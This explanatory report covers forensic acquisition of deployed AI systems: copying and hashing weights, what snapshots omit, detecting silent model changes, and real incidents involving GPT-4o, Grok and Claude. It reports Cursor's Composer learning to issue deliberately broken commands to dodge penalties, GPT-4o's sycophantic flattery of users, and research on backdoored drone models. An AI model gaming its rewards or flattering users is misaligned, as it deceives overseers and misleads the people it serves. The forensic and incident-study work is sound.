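# Live and static acquisition of deployed AI systems: what a copy of the weights records about an incident

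## How do investigators copy a computer, and what are the parts of a deployed AI system?

Digital forensics is the practice of collecting and examining computer data so that investigators, and sometimes courts, can establish what happened. Investigators first copy the data, a step called acquisition. Static acquisition copies stored data from a system that is switched off or otherwise not changing. Live acquisition copies data, especially the contents of memory, from a running system, which changes during the copying. Investigators now face the same choice with AI systems, including assistants built on large language models, which are programs that generate text and can operate other software.

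In a hypothetical case, a company uses an AI assistant to process its suppliers' invoices. On Tuesday afternoon the assistant changes one supplier's bank details and pays £40,000 into a stranger's account. On Friday the firm that runs the assistant gives an investigator a drive containing the model's weights, which are the numbers the model learned in training, stored as files and loaded to run it. The files may well be complete and genuine, but how much the investigator can learn from them about Tuesday depends on what a copy of any computer can show and on how much of the assistant was ever in those files.

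### Copying a machine that has stopped

In static acquisition, the investigator mainly wants the computer's disk. If the machine is running and nobody needs what is in its memory, the investigator pulls the power cable out of the back. Brezinski and Killalea (2002) warn in *Guidelines for Evidence Collection and Archiving* that an orderly shutdown is riskier, because an intruder may have altered the shutdown scripts to destroy evidence. If the machine is already off, the investigator leaves it off. Kennedy and Day (2014) explain in *Procedures at Digital Crime Scenes* that starting it would change its contents and might set off a script that wipes the drive.

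The examiner then connects the disk to a second computer through a write-blocker, a device or program that lets the computer read the disk but not write to it. Without one, even reading a disk can change it, for instance by updating the record of when a file was last opened.

Investigators must then copy every bit on the disk, not only the files a user would see. *Guide to Integrating Forensic Techniques into Incident Response*, a 2006 manual from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, explains why. Deleting a file usually removes only the pointer to it, and the data stay on the disk until something overwrites them. Disks also allocate space in fixed units, so a 7-kilobyte file in a 32-kilobyte unit leaves 25 kilobytes unused, where pieces of older files can survive. A bit-for-bit copy, or image, includes this leftover data, which an ordinary backup skips. According to Kennedy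 and Day, imaging a one-terabyte disk takes around four hours under certain conditions.

To show that the image matches the disk, the examiner computes a hash, a short value calculated from the data. The hash changes if the data change. When Kennedy and Day added one space after the last full stop of a paragraph from their own chapter, they got a completely different hash. NIST has the examiner hash the original before copying, then the copy, and then the original again to show that the copying did not alter it.

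They also put the chance of two different images sharing a hash at 1 in 2<sup>128</sup>. That figure covers only accidental matches, and researchers can now deliberately construct different files that share a hash under MD5, the algorithm Kennedy and Day used, and under SHA-1, the one NIST preferred in 2006. The Scientific Working Group on Digital Evidence (SWGDE), a practitioners' body, takes this into account in its guidance. It asks for a NIST-approved algorithm in *Best Practices for Computer Forensic Acquisition* (version 2.1, August 2025) and recommends using several algorithms together in a June 2025 draft, *Best Practices for Digital Evidence Collection*.

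Finally, the examiner stores the original and a master copy and works only on another copy, so that both remain intact if the analysis damages it.

The same SWGDE draft covers data supplied by a third party, as in the invoice case. Staff without forensic training have often collected such data, by varying methods, so the recipient should hash it on arrival to set a baseline. If the investigator hashes the weight files on Friday, anyone can check a year later that they have not changed since then. That hash cannot show that these files were running on Tuesday. Showing that requires a hash recorded on or before Tuesday, along with evidence that the service was using the matching files when it made the payment.

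Pulling the plug on a computer erases its memory, including the list of running programs, the open network connections, unsaved documents and any passwords or encryption keys in use. Fragments may survive on disk, because operating systems move some memory into swap files and laptops save memory to disk when they hibernate. The loss is much worse if the disk was encrypted and the key was only in memory, because nobody can then read the data, even from an exact copy of the disk.

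### Copying a machine that is still running

Live acquisition can capture most of the data that cutting the power would destroy. An investigator can copy the memory, export the encryption keys, list the connections and save the open files. Sometimes it is the only option, because a company cannot switch off a server its business depends on, or the data sit on a remote machine that the investigator can reach only over a network.

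The examiner has to run a program on the machine, and loading it overwrites some of the memory. Plugging in the USB stick that holds the program also leaves a trace in the system's records. Williams (2012), in *ACPO Good Practice Guide for Digital Evidence*, the manual used by British police, warns that the examiner "WILL" cause changes, with the word in capitals. Examiners therefore test their tools in advance to learn what traces they leave, run them from their own media, write the output somewhere other than the suspect disk, and log every step.

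A second problem, which has no such remedy, is that the memory of a running machine keeps changing, so an examiner can't hash it before and after copying to verify the copy, as they could with a stopped disk. NIST advises against bit-for-bit copies of a whole device in use because nobody can validate a copy of changing contents. Kennedy and Day call the imaging of a live disk "not a repeatable process". A memory copy can also mix data from different moments, which practitioners call smear.

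Investigators have already used both methods on AI software, at least on personal computers. *Forensic Implications of Localized AI* (2026) examined three programs that run language models on a user's own machine: Ollama, LM Studio and llama.cpp. The researchers imaged the disks of test machines and captured memory during chats with the models. Memory can hold prompts that the software never writes to disk. A commercial assistant runs on someone else's servers, where an outside investigator cannot plug in a USB device.

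Since some evidence disappears faster than other evidence, the sequence of collection matters. The standard reference is the 2002 guidance by Brezinski and Killalea, which practitioners know by its number, RFC 3227. It gives this order of volatility, a ranking of evidence by how quickly it disappears:

1. processor registers and cache
2. routing table, ARP cache (a list of neighbouring machines on the network), process table, kernel statistics and memory
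3. temporary file systems
4. disk
5. remote logging and monitoring data
6. physical configuration and network topology
7. archival media

Brezinski and Killalea offer the list as an example and tell responders to work out the order for each system. Later guidance varies. Williams would copy memory first, because every other tool may overwrite part of it. SWGDE puts running processes and network connections ahead of memory, and notes that on some systems memory should come last because copying it can make the machine unstable. For AI systems, *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) proposes an order that begins with the memory of the chips that run the model and places the weights well below it.

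### What makes a copy forensically sound

If live acquisition always changes the machine, it might seem that only a static copy could be good evidence. Forensic practice does not go that far. McKemmish (2008), in *When Is Digital Evidence Forensically Sound?*, found practitioners using the term loosely, for everything from disk-copying software to whole investigations, and proposed a definition with two parts. The process must be transparent, meaning that others can test it, and it must preserve "the original meaning of the data". He then gave four criteria:

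- *Meaning.* The process has left the interpretation of the evidence unaffected.
- *Errors.* The examiner has identified the errors that occurred and explained them well enough to remove doubt about reliability.
- *Transparency.* Someone independent can examine and verify the whole process.
- *Experience.* The person doing the analysis has enough relevant experience.

One of McKemmish's four criteria allows the examiner to alter data only when this is "absolutely unavoidable", and the other three bear on how well the examiner can account for the alteration. A documented memory capture can therefore be forensically sound, while an undocumented disk image may not be.

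The British police principles reach a similar position by another route. The Association of Chief Police Officers (ACPO) received the first draft of its guide in 1998, and the four principles have changed little since. In the 2012 version they run roughly as follows:

1. Police and their agents should not change data that a court may later rely on.
2. Anyone who has to access original data must be competent to do so, and able to explain in evidence why the access was relevant and what it implied.
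3. Investigators should keep a record of every process they apply to the evidence, so that a third party with no part in the case can check each step and "achieve the same result".
4. Whoever leads the investigation must see to it that everyone follows the law and these principles.

The second principle covers cases where an investigator cannot follow the first. In the older wording that McKemmish quotes, it applied only in "exceptional circumstances". The 2012 text drops "exceptional", which fits a period when live acquisition was becoming routine.

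ACPO no longer exists, but its guide is still in use. According to the police listing for ACPO (2012), a national standards board reviewed the guide in March 2021 and found it current and relevant, though dated. Horsman (2020), in *ACPO principles for digital evidence*, questions whether the guide's four principles remain wholly valid and proposes eight replacements. Peter Yapp, who worked on the guide in the 1990s, would keep all four but soften the third. In SCL's *Computer forensics and the ACPO guide* (2021), he rewords it so that the third party should "where possible" achieve the same "or comparable" result.

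### Repeating an examination and repeating an event

The third principle is the most likely to cause confusion when the evidence is an AI model, because "the same result" can mean two different things.

If two examiners search copies of one disk image for a deleted email, both should find it in the same place and with the same words. Writing the email was an event that happened once and left traces on the disk, and the principle requires only that examiners can repeat their reading of those traces.

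Yapp's definitions of "repeatable" and "reproducible" both assume that the item doesn't change while people examine it. A procedure is repeatable if the same tools, used on the same item under the same conditions, give the same results. It is reproducible if different tools give substantially similar results on that item.

Two investigators can hash a set of weight files, list their contents and compare them with another version, and they should agree on every point. An investigator can also load the preserved model and run it again on the inputs from Tuesday's incident, if someone recorded them. This is called a replay. A replay is a new event because it generates new text, which may differ from Tuesday's. It is easy to mistake for another examination of the evidence because it uses the evidence and happens in a laboratory.

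Similarly, after a road accident, one engineer can measure the skid marks and another can measure them again. Either can also drive a similar car along the same road and brake at the same spot. The engineer may learn a lot about the brakes from that drive, but it adds nothing to the record of where the first car stopped.

An investigation can therefore satisfy the third principle even if the model never pays the stranger when it is run again. A second investigator only needs to start from the same files and logs, get the same hashes and find the same entries. If nobody recorded where a copy came from, showing that the model makes the payment again on demand doesn't make up for the missing record. Two laboratories might each run a thousand replays and report similar rates of wrongful payment, which would meet Yapp's softer standard of a comparable result. Those rates would measure how the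 model tends to behave on those inputs, but only records from Tuesday can show whether the inputs, the model and the surrounding software were the ones in use that day.

### One request, step by step

The assistant in the invoice case is a model with a lot of ordinary software around it. Services differ in detail, but a typical one would have handled Tuesday's request roughly as follows.

When an employee types an instruction to process the day's invoices, software builds a much longer text around it and sends that to the model. The text may include standing instructions that the employee never sees, descriptions of the available tools, earlier turns of the conversation, notes saved from previous sessions, and documents retrieved by a search. This report uses "context window" to mean all the text the model received for one response, though engineers also use the term for the maximum length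 of that text. On Tuesday, the context window included an email from a fraudster announcing new bank details for a supplier. The weights hold no trace of that email, because answering requests does not normally change them.

The software then cuts the text into tokens. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of a word, with a number in a fixed vocabulary. The weights are already loaded into the memory of accelerators, which are chips built for this kind of arithmetic. From the tokens and the weights, the model computes a score *z* for every token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

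*p*<sub>i</sub> = exp(*z*<sub>i</sub>) / Σ<sub>j</sub> exp(*z*<sub>j</sub>)

Here *p*<sub>i</sub> is the probability that token *i* comes next. The model's calculation ends there, and the service then picks a token, usually by sampling, which means choosing at random according to the probabilities. Suppose that at the decisive moment the token for "hold" has a probability of 0.97 and the token for "pay" has 0.03. The service will choose "pay" about three times in a hundred, and it did so on Tuesday. It then adds the chosen token to the text, and the model computes new probabilities for the next position, so everything that follows builds on that choice.

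While generating a response, the service keeps intermediate results for the text read so far in accelerator memory, so that it does not have to recompute the whole text for each new token. These stored results are called the KV cache, after the "keys" and "values" that the model computes for each token. A model with 80 layers that keeps 2,048 numbers per layer for each token, at two bytes a number, needs about 330 kilobytes per token, or about 33 gigabytes for a context of 100,000 tokens. Operators want to free that memory quickly, but some keep caches for a while in case another request begins with the same text. Engineers have also worked on moving caches to cheaper storage, and *A Flat KV Cache Storage Architecture for LLM Serving* (2026) cites several designs that place them on solid-state drives.

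To use the accelerators efficiently, the service groups requests from many users into a batch and computes them together, and the requests in the batch can change from one token to the next. A copy of an accelerator's memory, if anyone managed to take one, could therefore contain strangers' conversations as well as the employee's. Brezinski and Killalea tell collectors not to intrude on people's privacy without strong justification, and they had in mind ordinary servers with personal files on them.

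Filters may block a request before it reaches the model or withhold a reply after the model generates it. Many of these filters are smaller models with their own weights. The text the employee saw on the screen may therefore differ from what the model generated.

The money moved through a tool call. The model can only produce text, but some of that text follows an agreed format that the surrounding software recognises as a command. The software carries out the command, which might look up a supplier, change an account number or send a payment, and adds the result to the context. The model then continues from the longer text. One instruction from an employee can lead to dozens of these rounds, each with its own context window and random choices. The lookups return whatever the supplier database held at that minute, and its contents may have changed by Friday.

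The serving stack is the hardware, numerical code, batching, routing and filters through which a model answers requests. A large service runs many machines and often several versions of a model, and routing software decides which of them handles each request. Investigators therefore need to establish separately which weights were used to answer a particular request.

| Part of the system | Where it was during the request | What an investigator can usually find on Friday |
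|---|---|---|
| Weights | Files on disk, with a copy in accelerator memory | The files, unless the operator has deleted that version |
| Standing instructions, tool descriptions, filter settings | Configuration files or databases | The current version, which may not be Tuesday's |
| Conversation history and saved notes | Database | Whatever the operator and the user have kept |
| Assembled context window | Memory | Nothing, unless the service logged it |
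| Probabilities and random choices | Memory, for a fraction of a second | The chosen tokens, if the service logged the output |
| KV cache | Accelerator memory, sometimes a solid-state drive | Normally nothing |
| Batch and routing decisions | Memory of the scheduling software | Nothing, unless the service logged them |
| Effects of tool calls | Other systems, such as the bank's | Those systems' own records |

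The weights are the easiest item in the table to copy well. The service only reads them, so they don't change while it runs, and an examiner can copy and hash them much like a stopped disk without interrupting the service. The fraudster's email, the 3 per cent chance and the draw that went the wrong way were all in other rows of the table.

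## What does a copy of the weights contain, and what does it leave out?

The drive in the invoice case holds a weight snapshot, which is a copy of the weights at a given moment. In a typical snapshot, a few large files contain arrays of numbers called tensors. Each tensor has a name showing where it belongs in the network, a shape such as 4,096 by 4,096, and a number format. Smaller files usually come with the large ones, including a configuration file that gives the number of layers and a vocabulary file for turning text into tokens.

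If two investigators' hashes of these files match, they can be confident that they have exactly the same numbers. But the hashes can differ even when the models are identical. For example, repacking the same numbers into ten files instead of twenty changes every file's hash. An investigator who finds a mismatch should therefore compare the tensors themselves before concluding that the models differ.

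### What the weights can answer

An investigator who can run the copied model can test it as many times as the budget allows. They could measure a general tendency by sending it a thousand invoices and counting how often it pays a stranger. They can also check whether it recites private documents from its training data, or compare it with another model to see whether one derives from the other. They can also look for a backdoor, a behaviour that someone trained into the model to appear only when the input contains a particular trigger.

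Even the search for a backdoor depends on material from outside the weights. In *Towards AI Forensics*, Schneider and Breitinger (2020) imagined an attacker who retrains a delivery drone's image recognition so that it drops its parcel on a person. To study this, they trained small networks on a public image dataset, using randomly chosen image classes to represent landing sites and targets. They trained 30 unaltered networks, 30 in which the attacker had replaced the landing-site images with images of the target, and 30 in which the attacker had kept the landing-site images and added images of the target.

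The overall error rate was 0.44 in every group, so a general accuracy test would not have exposed either attack. Replacement was still easy to detect because those networks failed to recognise 99 per cent of the landing sites, compared with 40 per cent for the honest networks. When the attacker had only added the target, the networks failed on 42 per cent, which looks normal. They stood out only when the researchers showed them pictures resembling the target. About 57 per cent of those pictures triggered a drop, compared with about 1 per cent in the honest networks.

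An investigator therefore needs candidates for the trigger, and Schneider and Breitinger suggest pictures related to the incident, such as photographs of the victim. They also found that pictures resembling landing sites activated some of the same neurons as the public landing-site pictures, while those resembling the target activated almost none of them. If a picture triggers a drop but activates so few of these neurons, the investigator has reason to suspect tampering.

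In the invoice case, the nearest equivalent of the victim's photograph is the fraudster's email. If nobody kept it, the investigator can try invented emails but may never find the wording that mattered. The search is also likely to be harder than in the drone case, because a language model accepts far more possible inputs than a small image network does.

Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues (2026), in *FALC*, assessed how far current forensic methods can answer questions like these. FALC stands for Forensic AI Life Cycle, a catalogue of the traces that an AI system leaves, from the gathering of its training data to its daily use. The researchers paired questions with the traces that might answer them. For each pairing they judged whether established techniques are enough to obtain the traces, and whether they are enough to analyse them. Some of their ratings are:

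| Question | Main evidence | Obtaining it | Analysing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the model for, and what can it do? | Model files, training checkpoints, model code | Established techniques | New techniques needed |
| Has it memorised particular content? | Model files, training records | Established techniques | New techniques needed |
| Is it a stolen copy of another model? | Model files, base model, training records | Adapted techniques | New techniques needed |
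| Did someone replace the model during deployment? | Deployment pipeline, packaged software, hosting agreements | Established techniques | Established techniques |
| What did the AI system do? | Outputs, tool records, logs, databases | Established techniques | Established techniques |
| Which user input led to its actions? | Inputs, outputs, tool records, logs | Established techniques | New techniques needed |

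Copying the model files is thus a solved problem, but investigators still can't draw reliable conclusions from them. Most methods for explaining a model's output need valid inputs, which investigators may not have. Nobody has evaluated these methods for forensic use, and their unknown error would make the results hard to defend in court. Staeves and colleagues conclude that the model itself is "often best treated as a last resort", and would start with audit results, version histories and other ordinary documents.

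They also checked their catalogue against the US investigation of the 2018 crash in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian. They found 30 AI-related items in the public files. Most were policies and procedures, and none was the trained model.

The ratings are the researchers' own judgement. An investigator may still learn something from the weights in the meantime. If a model recites a customer's unpublished letter word for word, and nothing in the prompt supplied it, the letter was very probably in the training data. Failure to recite the letter is much weaker evidence that it wasn't in the training data, since a different prompt might have drawn it out.

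### Weights without code

Before running any of these tests, the investigator has to get the model to work, and the weights are not enough for that. Oygenblik, Dermendzhiev and colleagues, in *Achieving Zen*, which they presented at a security conference in February 2026, define a deep learning model *M* as a combination of four things:

*M* = (*MR*, *PR*, φ, *E*)

- *MR*, the mathematical representation, consists of the tensors, the weights, the biases (constants that the network adds within its layers), the layer types and a graph of how the layers connect.
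- *PR*, the programmatic representation, consists of the classes, functions and data structures in the code that implements the layers.
- φ maps each part of *MR* to the code that computes it. Several tensors can share one piece of code, but no tensor belongs to two pieces.
- *E* = (*H*, *D*, *S*) is the execution context. *H* is the hardware, *D* the dependencies, meaning the libraries that the code relies on, and *S* the runtime state, such as modules that the program loaded while running.

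A weight snapshot contains the numbers in *MR*. The rules for combining those numbers are often only in the code.

The researchers give the example of a drone whose image recognition model the manufacturer has customised and encrypted. Encryption protects the files on disk, but the drone has to decrypt the model in memory to use it. An investigator can use AiP, an earlier tool from the same group, to recover 230 tensors, 34 layers and 9.3 million weights from a copy of that memory. The recovered model still does not run, because one of its layers is an involution, an operation that standard formats do not include. Without the code for that layer, nobody can tell how to calculate with its weights. Converting the model to ONNX, a common exchange format, does not help, because ONNX also needs a definition of every non-standard layer.

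ZEN, the group's newer tool, recovers the missing code from the same memory copy. A Python program keeps a compiled form of its functions in memory while it runs. ZEN picked out the 342 functions that implement the model from the 59,054 in the drone's memory. It then compared the model with a library of known models and matched it to YOLOv5, a public image recognition model, with a similarity of 0.94 out of 1. The drone's version had nine extra classes of code, eight extra functions and three altered ones. After ZEN patched these into an ordinary installation of YOLOv5, the recovered model ran and scored 0.413 on a standard accuracy measure, the same as on the drone.

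Oygenblik and colleagues tested ZEN on seven public base models and 14 customised versions. ZEN matched all 21 to the correct base and got them all running. The ONNX route worked for the seven base models, whose code is public, but failed for 13 of the 14 customised ones. The exception was a version of YOLOv5 whose changes were in the code around the model.

Even a perfect score has limits for an investigator, because the researchers judged success mainly by average performance on test data. For the Llama language models, they gave the recovered model 100 passages of text and checked by hand that its output was reasonable. This check shows that the model works, but it would not detect a small shift in probabilities, such as a fall in the probability of "pay" from 3 to 2 per cent.

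A copy of the weights also leaves out the execution context, *E*. Oygenblik and colleagues call recovering it precisely "impractical", because libraries may be missing, versions may conflict and some settings exist only briefly. They use the base model's environment instead, and note that the resulting program is "distinctly different from model M". An approximate environment is probably good enough for finding a backdoor that works most of the time. It may not be enough for investigating an incident that depended on one unlikely token, because different hardware can shift the probabilities slightly.

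ZEN also identifies a model's relatives mainly by their code and structure, and ignores the values of the weights. Llama 3 scored 0.99 for mathematical similarity to Llama 2, although Meta trained the two models separately. A match of this kind can support a claim that someone reused a program, but an investigator would have to compare the weight values to show that someone copied a trained model.

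ZEN is meant for cases where the owner will not help. In the invoice case, the operator can hand over the code, library versions and settings along with the weights. The investigator should ask for them all at the same time, because the operator may update any of them the following week. Even then, the investigator would have only *M*, which is defined as a model ready to receive input and so does not include the fraudster's email.

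### What a language model service adds

A weight snapshot leaves out the hidden instructions, tools and filters around a commercial language model, and it may not contain all the weights.

Many services customise a model with an adapter, a small set of extra weights that the service combines with the original ones. In the most common kind, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, the service replaces a weight matrix *W* with

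*W*′ = *W* + *BA*

where *B* and *A* are two narrow matrices. If *W* measures 4,096 by 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With an inner width of 16, *B* and *A* together hold about 131,000, which is less than 1 per cent as many. An operator can therefore keep one copy of the base weights and load a different adapter for each customer. The base files have the same hash whichever adapter is in use. If the supplier of the invoice assistant had trained an adapter to process payments quickly, an investigator with only the base files would have a perfect copy of the wrong model.

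Operators also serve models at reduced precision, a practice called quantisation. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 35 gigabytes at 4 bits, so the smaller version is much cheaper to run. Rounding slightly changes nearly every weight, which changes some answers. The operator may keep the full-precision version as its master copy and hand that over in good faith, even though customers were using the rounded one. If the operator documented the conversion, the investigator can repeat it on the master copy and compare the result with the files on the servers.

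Hidden instructions are easier to overlook because they are short. One line telling the assistant to hold any payment to new bank details could have prevented Tuesday's loss. Someone may have deleted that line on Monday, or added it on Wednesday after the complaint came in, and the weights would be the same either way. The router may also have sent the request to an older version of the model, and a filter that should have stopped the payment may have been down. The investigator can copy the filter's weights, if it has any, but needs the service's logs to find out whether it was running.

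### Whether the copy is the model that acted

For most large models, a copy made on Friday has a good chance of matching the weights in use on Tuesday. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that developers freeze a frontier model's weights once they deploy it, and that a user's feedback in a chat does not change them. The weights normally change only when the developer releases a new version.

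Cursor makes a code editor with a feature called Tab, which suggests the programmer's next edit. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, September 2025) describes how the company retrains the Tab model on users' reactions. Tab handled over 400 million requests a day. Training rewarded suggestions that users accepted and penalised those they rejected. The method works properly only with data from the current version of the model, so Cursor released new versions throughout the day. Releasing a version and collecting the data for the next training step took an hour and a half to two hours.

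By March 2026 Cursor was doing the same with Composer, a model that can edit files and run commands. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle that takes about five hours. Cursor starts with billions of tokens from users' sessions, turns the users' responses into rewards, adjusts all the model's weights, runs a set of tests and then releases the new version. At that pace, up to 14 new versions could appear between Tuesday afternoon and Friday afternoon, all under the menu option "Auto". Cursor also compares versions by giving them to different users at the same time, so the time of an incident may not be enough to identify the weights.

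Frequent retraining can also introduce a fault and then remove it. At one stage, Composer learned to issue deliberately broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because the training process discarded those attempts instead of penalising them. Engineers noticed and changed the rewards. A customer harmed by such a fault might find no sign of it in a copy made a few days later. Finding it would require the version in use at the time, and Jackson and colleagues do not say how long Cursor keeps old versions.

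The people responsible for an incident may also change the model on purpose. In the drone attack Schneider and Breitinger describe, the attacker restores the original system after dropping the parcel, and they leave open the problem of detecting such a reset. An honest operator could create the same difficulty by rolling back to an earlier version on Tuesday evening to protect other customers.

Sometimes several companies hold different parts or versions of the model. Rush's *A technical report on Composer 2* states that Cursor built Composer 2 by further training Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. After outside reports, Moonshot's Kimi team confirmed this in March 2026 and said that Cursor used Kimi K2.5 through a platform run by another company, Fireworks, in a statement reproduced by the programmer and blogger Willison (2026). Moonshot's published files would give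 an investigator the base model without Cursor's further training.

Providers may also change what runs behind a model name that stays the same. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, developed a cheap way to detect such changes from outside. They send the single letter "x" and ask for one token in reply, along with the logarithms of the probabilities of the likeliest tokens. These numbers vary a little between identical requests, so the researchers average them over a sample and compare the averages from two periods:

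*S* = (1/*n*) Σ<sub>i</sub> |*a*<sub>i</sub> − *b*<sub>i</sub>|

Here *n* is the number of different tokens in the samples, and *a*<sub>i</sub> and *b*<sub>i</sub> are the average log probabilities of token *i* in the earlier and later periods. To test whether *S* is large enough to matter, the method shuffles the samples between the two periods many times and counts how often a difference as large arises by chance. In laboratory tests, the method could detect a single step of extra training.

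They then checked 189 services from ten providers every hour for more than four months. They detected nine changes across 14 services at Fireworks, six across 18 at Lambda, two across four at Azure, one across four at Crusoe, seven across 36 at Nebius and 11 across 71 at Chutes.

Fireworks had the highest rate, at 2.2 changes per service per year. If changes came at random at that rate, the chance of at least one would be about 2 per cent between Tuesday and Friday and about 67 per cent over six months, so the risk depends heavily on how soon the investigator makes the copy. The rate also covers more than changes to the weights, because the test responds to new hidden instructions, different numerical software and different chips, and cannot distinguish these from retraining.

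Most services do not reveal their token probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 23 per cent of those the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, did so. The paper presents a test that needs only the text of the reply. The researchers turn the randomness of sampling down as far as the service allows, so that the model should nearly always choose the token with the highest score. For a few inputs, two tokens are almost exactly tied for first place, and the replies alternate between them. A tiny change to the model can break the tie, after which only one of the two tokens appears. The researchers find these inputs by sending random ones three times each and keeping those that produce different replies. They tried the method on 131 services from 34 providers.

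A customer could use either test without the provider's help. Neither can replace version attestation, which is a verifiable, timestamped link between an output and the model that produced it, because a change in the replies does not identify the files involved. Both tests also need a baseline from before the incident. If the customer started sampling on Wednesday, the results could show that the service stayed the same until Friday, but they would miss a change on Tuesday evening.

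## In known incidents, was the cause in the weights?

The invoice case is hypothetical, but several AI companies have published accounts of real incidents. Most are detailed enough to show roughly where the fault was and whether a copy of the weights made on the day of the incident would have contained it.

The weights contribute to everything a model does, and a different model might have reacted differently to the same input. Investigators therefore explain a particular incident by looking for what changed. The best evidence that a change caused the behaviour is that the behaviour stops when only that change is undone. Companies rarely get such a clean test during an incident, because they are trying to stop the harm and often change several things at once.

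### New weights under an old name

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began replacing GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, with an updated version, and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the model's sycophancy to training. The model writes responses, several reward signals score them, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the combined effect of this and other changes was to weaken the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

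A snapshot of the new weights would have captured this fault. An investigator with the right snapshot could have given the old and new versions the same instructions and questions and compared the answers. Late on Sunday night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the model's standing instructions, to reduce the sycophancy. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours. A conversation from Monday evening could have come from either set of weights, and the name GPT-4o would not show which. OpenAI had already released five major updates under that name in a year.

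The investigator would also have needed to know what to test for. OpenAI ran its usual evaluations on the new model before launch, and the results generally looked good. Users in a small trial seemed to like the model. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve a release measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the model.

Finding out why the model became sycophantic also requires training records, because the weights do not show which reward signals shaped them. Even with those records, OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and it published no experiment that removed one training change at a time. OpenAI also found that ChatGPT's saved memory of a user made the sycophancy worse in some cases, so an investigator looking into harm to one person would want that memory too.

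### Instructions that changed overnight

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI that replies to posts on the social network X. In May 2025 it began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into replies on unrelated subjects. In a statement reprinted by VentureBeat, xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. on 14 May. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and whoever made it bypassed xAI's review process. xAI reversed the change, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025).

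If that account is right, copies of the weights from before, during and after the incident would have been identical. The useful evidence was the exact wording of the prompt at each moment and a record of who had edited it. VentureBeat noted that xAI had released neither. The time of the change is also uncertain by an hour, because xAI gave it in Pacific Standard Time, but California was on daylight time in May. If xAI meant the label literally, the change happened at 4:15 local time. An investigator matching replies to versions of the prompt would need to know which time is correct.

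Grok also generated an explanation that attributed the incident to a "rogue employee". This explanation was most likely based on xAI's public statement, since Grok's replies repeated details from it, such as the new round-the-clock monitoring. It is therefore not useful as independent evidence of the cause.

xAI responded to the May incident by publishing Grok's prompts, so that the public could inspect every change. Two months later there was a worse incident, and the public prompt pointed to an obvious suspect. Over the 4 July weekend xAI had added a line telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, as Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reported. On Tuesday 8 July Grok posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI removed the line that day, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling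 itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025).

xAI later put the fault somewhere else. Its statement, quoted at length in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), describes an update at about 11 p.m. on 7 July to code that ran before the request reached the model. The update added old instructions that xAI had meant to retire, and it stayed live for 16 hours. An investigator who had saved the weights and the published prompt could have blamed the wrong sentence.

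To find the lines responsible, xAI ran ablations, tests that remove one part of a system at a time to see what changes, and identified three. The first told Grok to speak bluntly and not to fear offending people who are politically correct, the second to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third to reply like a human and keep things engaging. Together they led Grok to go along with earlier posts in a thread, including hateful ones. The tests required the instructions and the posts as well as a working copy of the model.

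xAI's explanation leaves room for the weights to have played a part. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that he was not surprised by the output, because such models are initially trained on unfiltered online text. He thought the new instructions had encouraged Grok to reproduce it. An investigator could test how much the weights mattered by giving other models the same instructions and the same threads. If most of them declined to join in, Grok's training would look more important than xAI's account suggests.

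Grok 4, the next version of the model, had a related problem within days. According to xAI's explanation, quoted in Willison (2025), Grok 4 had no surname, so when a user asked for one, it searched the web and found the viral "MechaHitler" posts that the earlier incident had produced. When a user asked what it thought about something, it looked up what xAI or Musk had said. xAI changed the prompt to stop both behaviors, but the new prompt included a note that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works" (The Decoder, 2025).

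Where a company applies a fix is weak evidence of where the fault was. For example, OpenAI's Sunday-night change to the prompt reduced a problem that came from the weights.

The *New York Times* tested Grok's answers to see how far instructions could shift them. The Decoder reports that by 11 July xAI's updates had moved the answers to the political right on more than half of the questions. Grok still leaned left on social topics such as abortion and discrimination. Most of the shifts came from short changes to the prompt, and the answers that didn't change probably depended more on training. Someone who sees only the answers can't completely separate the effects of the prompt from those of training, because xAI may also change the model between rounds of questions.

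### The same weights on faulty servers

Between August and early September 2025, Anthropic's Claude models gave some users noticeably worse answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* attributes this entirely to bugs in the serving stack, none of which involved a change to the weights.

On 5 August the service began sending some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers that Anthropic had set up for an upcoming context window of a million tokens. At first this affected 0.8 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August a routine load-balancing change sent many more requests to those servers, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, the share reached 16 per cent. About 30 per cent of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server.

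The routing was also "sticky", meaning that a user's follow-up messages tended to go back to the same server, so one customer could repeatedly get bad responses while another using the same model noticed nothing. The share of affected requests also varied by platform, peaking at 0.18 per cent on Amazon's and staying below 0.0004 per cent on Google's.

A separate error, introduced on 25 August, affected servers using TPUs, Google's AI accelerators. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never have appeared, so a user who asked a question in English might see a Thai word in the answer. The error affected two Opus models until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September.

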